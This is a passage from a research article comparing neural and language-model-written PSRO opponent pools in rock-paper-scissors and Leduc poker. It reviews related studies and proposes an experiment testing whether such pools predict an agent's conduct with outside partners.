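|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| IMPALA trained on the bots and a copy of itself | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
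| Gemma 3 (27B), a language model choosing every throw | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Code, linear refinement, five opponents shown | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Code, zero-shot, opponents described | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Code, AlphaEvolve, opponents described | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Two IMPALA agents trained together | 16.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Random throws | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Code, zero-shot, no information on opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
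| Neural PSRO | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

Neural PSRO did worse than random throws on every measure. The best-balanced code variant did far better, and nearly matched a language model that needs 1,000 calls to play one match. Writing the whole pool by linear refinement takes at most 220 attempts at a program, and the finished programs play without calling a model. The variant's scores are probably slightly too high, because Hennes and colleagues picked it as the best of 14 variants compared on the same 43 bots.

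AlphaEvolve had the smallest worst loss of the 14 code variants but also the lowest average return. According to the paper, the equilibrium gives weak programs little weight, so a powerful oracle concentrates on strong opponents and gains nothing by learning to exploit weak ones. For an evaluator, a better oracle can therefore produce a pool whose members have less experience with the weak and predictable partners an agent may meet.

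### How many opponents to show the model

A large pool's source code may not fit in a prompt, so Hennes and colleagues compared two ways to choose which opponents to show the model: only those whose equilibrium weight exceeds a threshold, or always the five with the highest weights. The table gives average return minus worst loss for each combination.

| Oracle and form of information | All opponents | Top five | Equilibrium support only |
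|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, descriptions | 63.5 | 55.8 | 46.9 |
| Zero-shot, code | −54.3 | 30.9 | 7.4 |
| Linear refinement, descriptions | 67.7 | −44.3 | −26.4 |
| Linear refinement, code | 84.5 | 122.1 | −125.8 |

In three of four pairings, showing the model five opponents worked better than showing it only those that passed the equilibrium filter. Only one of these differences is large compared with the variation between runs, so the finding rests mainly on that pairing. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the newest program, so the filtered prompt contains a single opponent and the model writes a narrow counter to it.

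If that's right, the filter failed because it dropped partners that still matter, which is also why equilibrium weights can make a poor test. The comparison also separates the effect of information from that of incentives, because in linear refinement the score that decides whether to try again always comes from the equilibrium mixture, whichever opponents the prompt includes. Showing the model other opponents was apparently enough to make its programs more robust. When the model received descriptions, which are shorter than code, showing all the opponents worked better than showing five.

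### Repeated poker

The second test was Leduc poker over 100 hands, which gives a player time to learn an opponent's habits. There were only three outside opponents. One plays a near-equilibrium strategy computed for a single hand with the CFR+ algorithm. Another always calls, and the third folds whenever it can. The table shows average winnings per match.

| Player | Against near-equilibrium | Against always call | Against always fold | Average |
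|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, AlphaEvolve | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 | 49.3 |
| Code, linear refinement | −9.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 | 43.8 |
| Code, zero-shot | −19.6 | 99.7 | 41.0 | 40.4 |
| Neural PSRO | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 13.3 |
| The near-equilibrium strategy itself | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 39.8 |

Here the strongest oracle also had the highest average. AlphaEvolve's programs learned that the constant caller never folds, so they stopped bluffing and won far more from it than the equilibrium strategy did.

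The first column is a poor measure of exploitability, although the paper uses it as the worst loss. An equilibrium player doesn't look for weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who always plays rock breaks even against the equilibrium strategy of random throws but loses every throw to an opponent who plays paper. AlphaEvolve's mixture may be far more exploitable than its loss of 4.4 suggests, and none of these three opponents adapts to exploit it.

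When a partner is written as code, an evaluator can read how it will respond to an agent, but the comments are less dependable than the code. According to the description at the top of the best poker program, a "bravery" parameter adapts to the opponent, but the function that should adapt it only records which seat the program has. To learn whether a partner retaliates or forgives, an evaluator should check the code itself and then play against the partner.

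### What these comparisons leave open

Neural PSRO's poor result doesn't show that neural networks make bad partners. The same learning algorithm averaged 220 when it trained on the bots, and two copies that trained together at least avoided large losses. In PSRO, by contrast, each network learns to beat a few earlier policies, and the final mixture picks one network per match and keeps it for all 1,000 throws.

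The equilibrium of a pool can do badly against opponents from outside it. Suppose a pool contains three players: one always chooses rock, one always paper and one always scissors. The equilibrium of their payoff table gives them equal weights. But against the 43 bots these players average −610, −614 and −648, so the mixture averages −624. A player who chooses at random before every throw averages zero. Copybot beats all three on nearly every throw. An exact oracle would soon repair the pool, because a policy that watches the first throw can beat any of the three from then on. An oracle that fails to learn such a policy leaves the pool unchanged.

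A weak oracle could account for much of the gap between the neural and code versions. Li and colleagues avoid this problem when comparing meta-strategy solvers by calculating exact best responses, so differences in training can't affect the result. The comparison of code with neural networks has no such control. It would help to know how much each new policy, neural or code, gained against the mixture it was meant to beat.

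The language model may also have seen the test bots in its training data, since the competitions are more than twenty years old and the bots are public. With no information about its opponents, the model wrote programs that averaged 135.3, though they lost 614.2 to the bot that beat them most heavily. The best single program averaged 238, which would have placed it between second and third among the bots. It combines 32 predictors and models how its opponent is predicting it, much as Iocaine Powder does. Hennes and colleagues accept that the training data probably included strategies for the game, but argue that the model still had to respond to a particular mixture of new programs. General programming skill could also explain the 135.3. Testing with bots written after the model's training, or with an unfamiliar game, would help to decide between these explanations.

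All these scores measure how well the final mixture plays, but an evaluator needs to know how well the pool tests other agents, which can be very different. The three constant players are weak competitors, but they would show whether an agent notices and exploits a fixed pattern. A partner that throws at random is almost impossible to beat, but every agent averages zero against it, so its results can't distinguish a good agent from a bad one.

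### Pools written by one language model

Other researchers have put language models into the same loop, usually with less outside testing. *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLM-PSRO, the direct predecessor of the code method, and applied it to checkers. A 7-billion-parameter model received the code of the current equilibrium mixture and wrote several candidate programs, and the one with the best win rate joined the pool. Each run started with three programs and added five. Over 20 runs, the original three ended with about a quarter of the equilibrium weight on average, below the three-eighths they would have had if all eight were equally good. So the later programs were better at beating the pool, but Bachrach and colleagues did not test them against programs from outside it.

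Language models can also choose moves directly. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) used Llama 2, now an old model, in five small games. In their version of PSRO, the model repeatedly suggests a response to a strategy drawn from the current equilibrium, and its most frequent suggestion joins the pool, even if a rarer one would earn more. In Blotto, the model on its own favoured 13 of the 45 possible ways to divide its troops, and 12 of those were easy to beat. Each of its two favourites left two battlefields empty and could at best draw.

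The loop reduced this problem but did not remove it. Exploitability in Blotto, where the most a player can lose is 1, fell to 0.27 with PSRO and to 0.22 when the model responded to all earlier rounds equally. It rose again once Kempinski and colleagues began dropping old strategies from the PSRO pool to save computation, which is another reason to keep every policy. They also prove that a simplified version of the loop reaches an equilibrium if the model has some chance of suggesting every strategy. The proof relies on the pool eventually containing every strategy in the game, so it guarantees little in practice. The condition still matters, because a strategy that the model never suggests can never enter the pool. They note that the common practice of discarding unlikely words when sampling from a language model may break this condition.

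*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a test of conduct. It uses PSRO to choose instructions for negotiators. In a fruit-trading game, the starting instructions were to be calm, assertive or submissive, or to use any tone. Each round sampled new instructions at random, tried them against the current equilibrium and kept the one with the highest payoff. The run added "angry", then "relaxed", then "enthusiastic". An evaluator could use such partners to see whether an agent treats an angry customer differently from a relaxed one.

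But models from the same family, PaLM 2, wrote the messages and calculated the payoffs. If the family can't write a convincing threat, or misjudges what a deal is worth, the loop cannot correct it. The labels may also be wrong, since in a debating game a separate model recognised the intended style of argument in 75 of 100 messages. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that a finite run can never explore all of language.

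None of these studies directly measures whether partners from one model share its blind spots, but Hennes and colleagues report results that bear on it. They had four sizes of Gemma 3 choose every throw against the 43 bots, and 13 bots beat all four. Most of the 13 are strong programs that could be expected to win, but one follows a fixed sequence and ignores its opponent. The models lost 34, 45, 14 and 7 points per match to it, from the smallest model to the largest. The first two losses are well beyond chance. The bot uses De Bruijn sequences, which contain every short pattern equally often, so an agent that expects a pattern to continue as it did last time will usually be wrong. The smaller models apparently shared this habit, and the largest may not have it.

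The risk is greater for conduct, because a model may avoid writing some kinds of partner. For example, the aggressive strategies that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for the prisoner's dilemma were mild, so a pool written entirely by that model could lack harsh partners even if the prompt asked for them.

A loop can still take a model beyond its first attempts. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), the best programs join the pool of opponents and the hardest opponents get more weight. The model produced tactics that the starting programs lacked, including searching ahead. In *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, Ke, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 write programs that solve packing and routing problems and programs that generate difficult problems. The resulting solvers did better on varied problems, including public benchmarks from outside the loop, than solvers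 produced by the same search with a fixed source of training problems. But Ke and colleagues always took a small share of the training problems from a fixed generator to prevent early over-specialisation.

A model that writes tests can write useless ones. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-5.2 write mazes that defeat the current mixture of policies, and uses hand-written checks to establish that the mazes can be solved. Partner pools need a similar check against partners that sabotage the task. Using several unrelated models and adding partners from people or older programs is the sensible precaution against shared blind spots.

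### How to test a pool as a test

No published study seems to use a PSRO pool to score the dispositions of a separate agent, such as its willingness to cooperate or exploit. Existing experiments use pools to train agents, solve games or compare skill. The following experiment would test whether an agent's scores against a pool predict its conduct with partners outside the pool.

The game could be an iterated prisoner's dilemma that ends at an unpredictable point after ten rounds on average. The researchers would prepare 20 agents based on different language models and give half of them known faults through training or hidden instructions. One might exploit partners who never retaliate, while another might never forgive a single defection. They would then test every agent with five pools of 20 partners each:

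| Pool | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Neural PSRO, several seeds | the standard method |
| Code PSRO, several language models | a different kind of oracle |
| Code PSRO, one language model | shows the effect of shared blind spots |
| Programs from several models, written without the loop | shows what the loop adds |
| Well-known hand-written strategies | the cheapest alternative |

They would also need about 40 outside partners, such as tournament entries, chosen before anyone builds the pools. Each agent's instructions must stay the same throughout. For each agent $a$, the researchers would measure a rate of conduct, such as how often it defects against a partner who has always cooperated. With $c_{\text{pool}}(a)$ and $c_{\text{out}}(a)$ as the rates with the pool and with the outside partners, the pool's error is

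$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_a\bigl|c_{\text{pool}}(a)-c_{\text{out}}(a)\bigr|.$$

The researchers would also count how many planted faults each pool reveals. They would split the outside partners into two halves and predict the results for one half from the results for the other, which would show how small an error is realistic. Because the records keep each partner's results separate, the researchers could also use the same matches to compare equal, equilibrium and α-Rank weights.

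With 50 matches per pairing, the experiment takes 140,000 matches. If all the partners are programs, these matches require about 1.4 million calls to the evaluated models, which would cost about $1,400 at an assumed $0.001 per call. Human partners would cost more, but they would make a better outside group for agents that will deal with the public.

The most informative comparison is between the code PSRO pool from several models and the programs those models wrote without the PSRO loop. If both predict conduct equally well, training best responses adds nothing to the test. If the hand-written strategies also predict it as well, an evaluator can skip the training.

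A smaller version could use existing rock-paper-scissors programs. Researchers would play each of the 43 bots against every program in a finished code pool. They would then check whether results against the pool rank the bots in the same order as their results against one another, and whether the pool reveals each bot's worst loss. This would test how well the pool evaluates skill, but not conduct, and would require only some new matches.
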